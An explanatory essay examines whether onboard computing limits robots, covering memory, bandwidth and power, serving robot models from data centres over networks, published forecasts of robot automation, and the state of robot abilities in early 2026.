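Memory has doubled with each generation of robot computer. According to Chiam and colleagues, the Jetson Xavier had 32 GB, the AGX Orin 64 GB and Thor 128 GB. Two more doublings would give 512 GB, which would hold the model and leave only 12 GB for everything else. The three generations appeared in 2018, 2022 and 2025, so at the same pace a 512 GB computer would arrive in about 2032.

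Robot makers may not want to pay for the most memory available. NVIDIA announced two smaller Thor modules in July 2026, with 32 GB and 16 GB of memory, and said the 32 GB version would reduce costs at a time of high memory prices. It also reported that the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots had cut their programs' memory use by up to 15 GB so they could buy the 32 GB Orin instead of the 64 GB one. Chiam and colleagues add that most new memory production goes to data-centre chips. The researchers still expect the largest Jetson in each generation to have more memory than the last, but a typical robot may have much less.

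The 32 GB module also shows how much bandwidth matters. It has less than half the rated arithmetic speed of the largest Thor but the same 273 GB/s of bandwidth, and NVIDIA claims it runs robot models at a similar speed.

Memory bandwidth would be the main problem for a trillion-parameter planner. Reading its 500 GB of parameters at Thor's speed takes 1.8 seconds, and if the model uses all of them, the computer has to read them once for every token. Bandwidth has also grown more slowly than memory capacity, doubling from about 137 GB/s on Xavier to 273 GB/s on Thor while capacity quadrupled. If bandwidth doubles again over the next two generations, each token will take 0.9 seconds and a 50-token plan about 46 seconds.

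Reading the whole model 10 times a second would take 5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 18 times Thor's. If bandwidth doubles every seven years, robot computers would reach that speed in about 2054, long after they have enough memory. At today's efficiency, reading 5 TB/s from a separate memory chip would also use 200 W, twice the 100 W budget, not counting arithmetic.

A mixture-of-experts model that used 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token would be much faster, because it would read only 16 GB per token. At 546 GB/s, the bandwidth expected for 2032, that takes 29 ms, and a 50-token plan takes 1.5 seconds. Interpreting the camera images would still use most of the experts and take up to 0.9 seconds, so the robot could make a new plan about every 2.4 seconds. That would be fast enough to decide which room to clean next, but a smaller model would have to control the robot's movements.

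Maheshwari's tests on Thor show the same advantage at a smaller scale. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time generated 226 tokens a second, compared with 79 for a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters.

### Seven robots on one chip

A robot connected to a data centre avoids most of these limits. Chiam and colleagues argue that open-ended work will need models too large for a robot's computer, and that sharing data-centre chips between robots uses scarce chips and memory more efficiently. The robot's own computer would need only 20 to 30 W to process camera images and communicate with the data centre.

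They tested this by running DreamZero on one B300, a newer NVIDIA data-centre chip. Each call to the model gave a robot its next 1.6 seconds of movement, so the next response had to arrive within that time to prevent a pause. The chip served the robots in turn. They assumed that the chip was close to the robots, with a network round trip of 10 ms. With seven robots, 99% of the responses arrived within 1.16 seconds and no robot had to pause. A server with eight such chips could therefore control 56 robots.

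The result depends heavily on the 1.6-second allowance. DreamZero's developers used two chips to give one robot about seven updates a second. In the test, seven robots share one chip, and each may get an update only every 1.6 seconds. If someone moves a cup just after the robot takes a picture, the robot may reach for the old position. Chiam and colleagues also used fewer passes through the network without the retraining this normally requires, and they did not check whether the robots would still do their tasks well.

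By the same numbers, DreamZero may soon fit on a robot if slow updates are acceptable. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a B300 has about 14 times Thor's computing speed, so when seven robots share one, each uses at most the equivalent of two Thors. A robot computer with twice Thor's speed, perhaps one generation away, could therefore run DreamZero at the same pace. To do so on 100 W, it would need about 2.6 times Thor's efficiency, which would come in 2028 or 2029 if efficiency doubles every two or three years.

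The saving in chips is also small at this scale. Chiam and colleagues estimate that sharing a data-centre chip takes less silicon per robot only when more than about seven robots share it, and the B300 could serve only about seven. For memory, the break-even point is about five robots. They acknowledge that a million robot chips in 2030 would take only about ten thousand silicon wafers, which is tiny compared with data-centre demand. However, their comparison assumes one Thor per robot, which is too slow for DreamZero.

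Vision-language-action models are easier to share because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for several robots. Chiam and colleagues expect the number of robots a chip can serve to grow almost in proportion to the number of requests it processes together. Pohland and colleagues measured a smaller gain. An A100 took 63 ms to process one request to π0.5 and 158 ms to process four together, which is 1.6 times as fast as processing them one by one. Still, four robots sharing the A100 would each wait about 10% longer than a robot with its own Thor.

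### Network delay

A fast chip can make up for the time that data spends on the network. Jiang and colleagues calculated the total response time for π0 on different connections:

| Where π0 runs | Connection | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Thor on the robot | None | 53 ms |
| B100 nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms |
| B100 nearby | 5G | 28 ms |
| B100 nearby | 4G | 73 ms |
| B100 in a distant data centre | 4G | 273 ms |

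These figures are for one robot under ideal network conditions. In a real building, robots share the network. Pohland and colleagues had several machines send data over the same Wi-Fi network, each at about the rate of one of their robots. The average round trip for another device rose to nearly 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms. Such variation is a problem because each set of movements must reach the robot on time, even if the average delay is low.

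When π0.5 ran on a desktop computer, adding a delay of about 10 ms in each direction, with random variation, lowered the success rate on the tape task from 80% to 70%. Running it on the faster A100 brought the rate back to 80%. If each rate comes from 20 attempts, as in the main tests, the difference is only two attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Video from three cameras took about 100 megabits a second without loss of quality. At that rate, a few dozen robots would overload a typical network. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second avoided the overload but made the robots less successful. Chiam and colleagues suggest designing the cameras and compression for the model rather than human viewers, so that the images keep the details a robot needs.

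Splitting a model between the robot and the data centre can be slower than running it in either place. Jiang and colleagues calculated the delay if π0's planning part ran on a server and its action part on the robot. The action part uses a large record of the planner's internal calculations, and downloading that record alone takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G. Thor could run the whole model in 53 ms. A split is more practical if the planner sends only a short instruction, such as which cupboard to open, and the robot doesn't have to wait for it. The action part then has to interpret more of the scene by itself, so more of the model has to be onboard.

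### What has to stay on the robot

A network can also fail completely. A robot may lose its connection for a moment when it moves between two Wi-Fi access points, or for hours when it goes into a basement. Chiam and colleagues accept that every robot needs a simple local controller for such cases, along with timers that detect a lost connection and reject movements based on old images.

People who favour local computing want the whole model to run near the robot, not just a simple backup. *VLA-HWBench* argues that this is especially important where wireless connections are unreliable or where cameras record private scenes that should not leave the building. A server in the same building would solve the privacy problem but not the unreliable connections. Distance can also rule out a server. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that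 its docking model would take at least 340 ms on Thor. Just sending a radio signal from the Moon to Earth and back takes about 2.6 seconds.

Most robots therefore need to carry only a controller that can safely finish or abandon any task they have started. A wheeled robot in an empty corridor can safely stop, but a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has to stay on its feet, find a free surface and put the pan down. A robot helping someone out of bed has to support that person until they are safe. These skills require good perception and movement, which are hard for machines, but the robot does not need to know how to do every other job.

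Such a controller needs less computing than one with all of a person's abilities, although nobody has measured how much less. If robots can get the other abilities over a good network, the dates calculated from chip efficiency apply mainly to robots that need human-level abilities without a connection, such as those in mines, on remote farms or in buildings after an earthquake.

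## Forecasts from 2023 to 2026, and whether computing is what holds robots back

Recent forecasts of when machines will do people's physical work give little weight to how much computing a robot can carry. They depend on how fast AI learns physical skills, how capable and durable robot bodies become, and how fast factories can build them. That emphasis seems right for now, because as of 2026 some of the best robot models already run on data-centre chips outside the robot, where power isn't a constraint, and robots still fail at much ordinary housework.

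### A 0.4% chance by 2043

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, and they defined the transformative kind as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. Nearly all human work includes physical work, so the forecast depends on robots as well as on software. They divided it into ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps succeed:

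| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AI that replaces one person costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AI past 2043 | 70% |
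| Problems caused by AI do not delay it past 2043 | 90% |
| Wars do not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Pandemics do not delay it past 2043 | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not delay it past 2043 | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, and those for the five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%. Someone who is certain of the first three steps, and so has no doubts about the AI itself, still gets only 10% from the other seven.

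The $25 threshold limits only the price, so a robot controlled from a data centre would count. The 2043 forecast therefore doesn't estimate when such a controller could fit inside the robot.

### Steps that can make up for each other

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that strength in one step can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need less computing, and a more capable AI can get useful work out of a cruder robot. He compared the calculation to saying that the sum of five random numbers has a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, because each number has an even chance of being above its own average. The true chance is 1 in 2, because a high number can cancel out a low one.

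Sanders replied that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, which accounts for the links between them. The 46% for chips and electricity, for example, would be much lower if cheap, capable AI had not already arrived. This answers the complaint that the steps are correlated but not Christiano's point, because a future still counts as a failure in the multiplication if one step falls short, even when another goes far better than it needed to.

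Christiano also suspected that some of the figures were not probabilities of events. He understood the 70% for war as the factor by which thinking about war had lowered the forecast. In that case, he argued, the list should also include developments that would bring AI sooner, above all AI that does its own research. He and Sanders agreed that they probably disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself.

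Another critic, whom Sanders quotes in a reply, thought the paper's estimate of the risk of delay was too high. The critic argued that technical steps with only a 1% chance of happening by 2043 will probably happen at the last moment if they happen in time at all. That would leave little time afterwards for a war to interfere. Sanders drew the opposite conclusion, that even a short delay would make an AI due just before 2043 miss the deadline. The disagreement has little effect on the result, because removing all five delay steps raises the probability only from 0.4% to 1.1%.

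### The cost of a worker's computing

The third step has the lowest probability, and Christiano was more sceptical of it than of any other. He read it as allowing 1 million to 10 million operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, where Carlsmith had allowed 1 to 100. The higher range puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. According to Christiano, it came from the computation needed to imitate a single neuron closely, which is the same kind of evidence as the deep network that gave 10²¹ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's comparison of neuron models.

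Christiano argued that existing machines already contradict such a figure. By that figure, copying the brain's visual areas should take millions of times more computing than anyone has ever used, yet programs match people on many tests of vision. Boston Dynamics' walking robots seemed to him to control their bodies better than small animals do, with about one operation per synapse. Sanders denied that the forecast assumed a precise simulation of neurons. He expected the first AGIs to be expensive and uneven, and better than people at a growing number of tasks. Christiano said the paper also gave a 20% chance that software would be 1,000 times as efficient as biology.

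Chip prices since then allow a rough test. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If a chip works day and night for four years, its price can be spread over about 35,000 hours. The last column assumes that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measured:

| Computing needed | Chip cost per hour, end of 2025 | Year in which it falls to $25 |
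|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | $0.32 | already lower |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $32 | 2026 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | $32,000 | 2043 |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | $320,000 | 2049 |

These costs are too low because they leave out electricity and other equipment and assume that the chip always runs at its rated speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the cost had to fall by a factor of at least 100,000. A probability of 16% for this step is reasonable if the brain does 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more, but the step should be close to certain if Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is enough.

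If the higher estimate is right, every human-level robot would also have to be controlled from a data centre, unless engineers found a different way to build chips. To do 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 100 W, a chip inside the robot would need to do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per watt, which is over 200 times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the maximum for ordinary transistors at 4-bit precision.

### Practice and bodies

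Christiano could not see why slow learning would delay AI for long. People learn most physical skills from scratch within about ten years, and tens of thousands of copies of an AI can practise at once. He thought that 10,000 rounds of practice, with many copies in each round, might be enough to learn a skill. If each round lasts an hour, that takes a little over a year.

Sanders answered that the slow part is the cycle of deploying a machine, gathering data, training on it and deploying the machine again. A program can learn Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game exactly and tell who won. Engineers have no exact simulation of traffic, and they need people, including test drivers, to judge what the car did. Sanders wrote that self-driving cars were then learning more slowly than teenagers.

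Self-driving cars have since given both of them some support. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in Asterisk magazine, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says that the robotaxi company Waymo basically has working technology. But he recalls that its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

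Sanders also thought that existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs, even with a human-level AI in control. Human bodies repair themselves, need little maintenance, last for decades and are full of sensors. As evidence, he pointed out that remotely operated robots are rare, even though many people would be happy to operate one for $1 an hour. Christiano thought that an AI well beyond human level could manage with existing bodies, but he assumed that a human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies.

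Remote operation is a good test of whether computing holds robots back, because a human brain takes over from the robot's computer. If the work still goes badly, the fault lies with the body or the connection. The test can't separate those two, and an operator who watches a screen and can't feel what the robot touches is at a disadvantage. Robot makers now routinely use remote operation to produce training data. If a robot learns to turn a key from such demonstrations, its body can turn one, so its later failures are mostly failures of control.

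Robot prices have fallen far enough for a fairer test of Sanders's claim. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, lists the Unitree G1 humanoid at $13,500 and 1X's Neo at $20,000 to buy or $500 a month to rent. A rented Neo used eight hours a day costs about $2 an hour. With a remote operator paid $1 an hour, it would still be far cheaper than a professional cleaner, who costs an American household $175 a visit on average. If remotely operated robots remain rare at these prices, Sanders is probably right about their bodies.

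The fifth step, on chips and electricity, has gone well so far. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The steps about war, pandemics and depressions remain open until 2043.

### Half of world output by 2045

The essay *Android Dreams* (2025) is far more optimistic. Its author, who had worked on AI for Tesla's Optimus humanoid and at the robot company Dyna, predicts that robots controlled by AI models will account for half of the world's GDP by 2045. The essay's announcement, reproduced in *Research Notes*, also predicts that robots will outnumber people by 2045 and that embodied general intelligence (EGI), a general ability to act in the physical world, will arrive by 2031.

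These dates allow about five years of research and then 14 years to build and install the robots. The author calls robotics the hardest domain of AI but thinks several new training strategies offer clear paths to EGI. The author also expects investment to remain plentiful, partly because Americans see Chinese manufacturing as a threat. These views come from conversations with researchers and experience at the two companies.

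Building that many robots by 2045 would take very fast growth. If factories make 10,000 humanoids in 2026, about the present scale, and double production every year, they will have made 10.5 billion by the end of 2045, about half of them in the final year. That is somewhat more than the number of people likely to be alive then. If production doubles every 18 months instead, the total passes the human population around 2054. The essay counts robots of every kind, so humanoids would not have to reach these numbers alone.

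Billions of robots that each do a few jobs well could fulfil the prediction, even if not all of them match people. If robots outnumber people and each group produces half of world output, the average robot produces less than the average person.

They would not have to carry their controllers either, because the prediction covers any robot that an AI model controls, and the model could run in a data centre. If 10.5 billion robots each had a computer as fast as Jetson Thor, together they would have 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 135 years of AI chip sales at the rate of late 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers could supply that in about five years, so robot factories are more likely than chip supply to limit how fast the robots can be built.

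### What robots could do in early 2026

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots' progress on 14 tasks, judging each task by the best robot available, whatever its shape. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator. Their lowest grade, "early research stage", means that robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means that they have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions. In a "pilot deployment", robots do the real job in a restricted area or role. "Production deployment" requires commercial use and proven economic value.

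| Task | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied items | Production | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
| Inspecting things underwater | Production | In commercial use for several years |
| Delivering food | Pilot | Paid deliveries in small zones |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs at Narita Airport |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
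| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate parts of the job only |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Water on the leaves and the floor |
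| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Only sockets that are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | Turns a key at a fifth of human speed |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | Robot holds the planks and a person does the screwing |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Cooks meat that a person has prepared |

The robots do well where the surroundings are stable or mistakes do little harm. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course without trouble, but it can't pick up a glass if its hand is 10 cm off. A warehouse owner can arrange the shelves to suit the robot, while a robot in a home has to adapt to whatever people have bought, moved or left dirty.

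Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Rivière and Denain consider this a secondary problem, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. At that schedule, a robot that takes two and a half times as long as a person does as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift. One that takes four times as long does five hours of human work. Slowness matters less at home, where a robot can fold the laundry while everyone is out.

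Reported speeds also need care. Dyna's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, supposedly at about 60% of human speed. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, so the 60% figure implies that a person takes a full minute to fold each one. The robot's 99.4% success rate is more impressive. Dyna's machines have since folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers, and 99% of the towels were acceptable. All the napkins and towels were simple and uniform.

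Rivière and Denain name transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, as the main bottleneck. They warn against assuming that a robot has this ability unless its company has shown it. For example, a Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. Nobody has shown it opening a different one. The company has stronger results for laundry and tidying. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another, trained on data from about 104 homes, made beds and put clothes in baskets in unfamiliar homes. Nearly full dishwashers and plates with dried food on them remain untested.

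Robots do much worse in tests covering a wide range of tasks than in the best demonstrations. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index.

### Touch, data or computing

One explanation for clumsy robots is that they can't feel what they hold. Cosima du Pasquier, founder of a company that works on robot touch, told Fortune (2025) that much research remains before truly humanlike robots arrive. Rodney Brooks also sees a problem with the training data. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion in Asterisk, he argues that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record the signals a human hand relies on. If so, nobody can collect the data that would teach a robot human dexterity.

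Collier also gives the usual reply, which is that a robot's hand might use sensors that people lack, just as self-driving cars make up for poor cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

Physical Intelligence's robots learned to turn a key and spread peanut butter using cameras and no sense of touch, after people had guided them through each task hundreds of times. The man who devised these challenges had expected both to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, he says he had "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with vision and simple grippers. This is good evidence that a robot can learn a particular delicate task by sight, but weaker evidence against Brooks, because the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the challenges, and touch may matter most with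 unfamiliar objects.

The supply of data is a problem even for robots that rely on cameras. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says future progress depends on high-quality training data and on combining large pretrained models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but robot makers must produce many of their examples one at a time. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe in an easy position, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. When the shoe and laces were messier, it succeeded only 40% of the time with 3,000 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of new data for most of its challenge tasks, because its model had already learned from many other tasks.

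Pretraining on many tasks generally helps robots. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. In nearly every case, a pretrained model adapted to the task matched or beat models trained only for that task. All the leading companies working on the hardest tasks now start from a pretrained model.

Anthropic tested how well its language models could supervise a vision-language-action model by judging the movements it proposed. Older language models interfered so much that the robot lost most of its performance. The newest ones recognised more of the movements that would fail and recovered most of that loss, though the robot still did better without a supervisor on tasks it already knew. On tasks it could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved its results. Large models therefore seem most useful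 for deciding what to do in unfamiliar situations, which is the slow planning layer's job. Figure already connects its robots to OpenAI's models over the internet to help them keep track of a job.

Robots controlled by data-centre chips are not clearly ahead of those with onboard computers, though they should be well ahead if onboard computing were the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence, which runs its π0.7 model on a data-centre chip, has the best evidence of skills transferring to new homes, but Figure's humanoid, which runs its Helix controller onboard, has given the most complete demonstration of loading a dishwasher. The comparison is loose, because the companies also differ in their data, robots and methods. The tape experiment by Pohland and colleagues was better controlled, since it used one model on several computers. The robot needed enough computing to keep up with its model,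 but a chip faster than Jetson Thor brought no further improvement.

That holds for existing models. A shortage of data can hide a shortage of computing, because a company with few demonstrations has little reason to train a very large model. If robot makers gather far more data and find that models ten times larger work much better in new homes, power and memory bandwidth will become the main limits again, because present robot computers will run those models too slowly.

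### Brains or bodies

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots' brains or their bodies are further behind. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. She and Lee forecast when there would be "self-sufficient AI", AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing in number even if everyone on Earth died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

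| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all human work at human cost or less | 0.4% chance by 2043 |
| *Android Dreams* | AI-controlled robots produce half of world GDP | 2045 |
| Cotra | AI sustains itself without people | more likely than not by the mid-2030s |
| Lee | The same | median in the 2070s |

Except for Cotra's and Lee's, the dates can hardly be compared because the events are so different. A robot that cleaned any kitchen as well as a person would still be far from able to mine quartz and repair chip factories. None of the three events in the table requires a robot to carry its own controller, since mines and factories can have their own data centres and networks.

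Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she suspects these would be much more useful with better control. If AI became good enough to use them, many bodies would already be available. She isn't certain, and would like to know whether $100 million could buy a really good robot hand or whether nobody knows how to make one.

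Lee thinks the hardware is far behind too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions. He is even more concerned about endurance. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Rivière and Denain's assessment supports him on batteries. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, and wheeled ones that last 10 to 20 hours struggle on slopes and rough ground.

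He also expects robots to take a long time to become common once they work. Six years before the discussion, he saw Starship's small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are not everywhere. Brooks makes the same point about technology in general, and considers making something work at scale orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

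Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a first humanoid with all the necessary human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones. If *Android Dreams* is right about 2031 and such a prototype appears that year, then by his estimate there would be that many robots sometime between 2041 and 2051. Even a billion would be only about a tenth of the number the essay expects by 2045.

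Cotra expects the prospect of profit to speed up automation, at least in chipmaking. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so automating its factories would be very profitable. Lee doubts that routine labour is the factories' main constraint. Much of the skill is unwritten knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine working, and he thinks it could take decades to restart the industry if all its workers disappeared. Cotra replies that AI could learn such things through on-the-job training or trial and error.

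Both expect a milestone before full self-sufficiency, when AI makes the decisions and people do whatever physical work robots can't. These people would wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. The work would be divided as it is in a robot whose planner runs in a data centre, except that a human nervous system would handle the fast control. Lee thinks this arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

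Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile.

He therefore expects many companies to keep choosing simple machines over humanoids. A robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job more cheaply and reliably while a person brings it the parts. But he accepts that cheap, durable humanoids could be very useful even with poor hands, if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.
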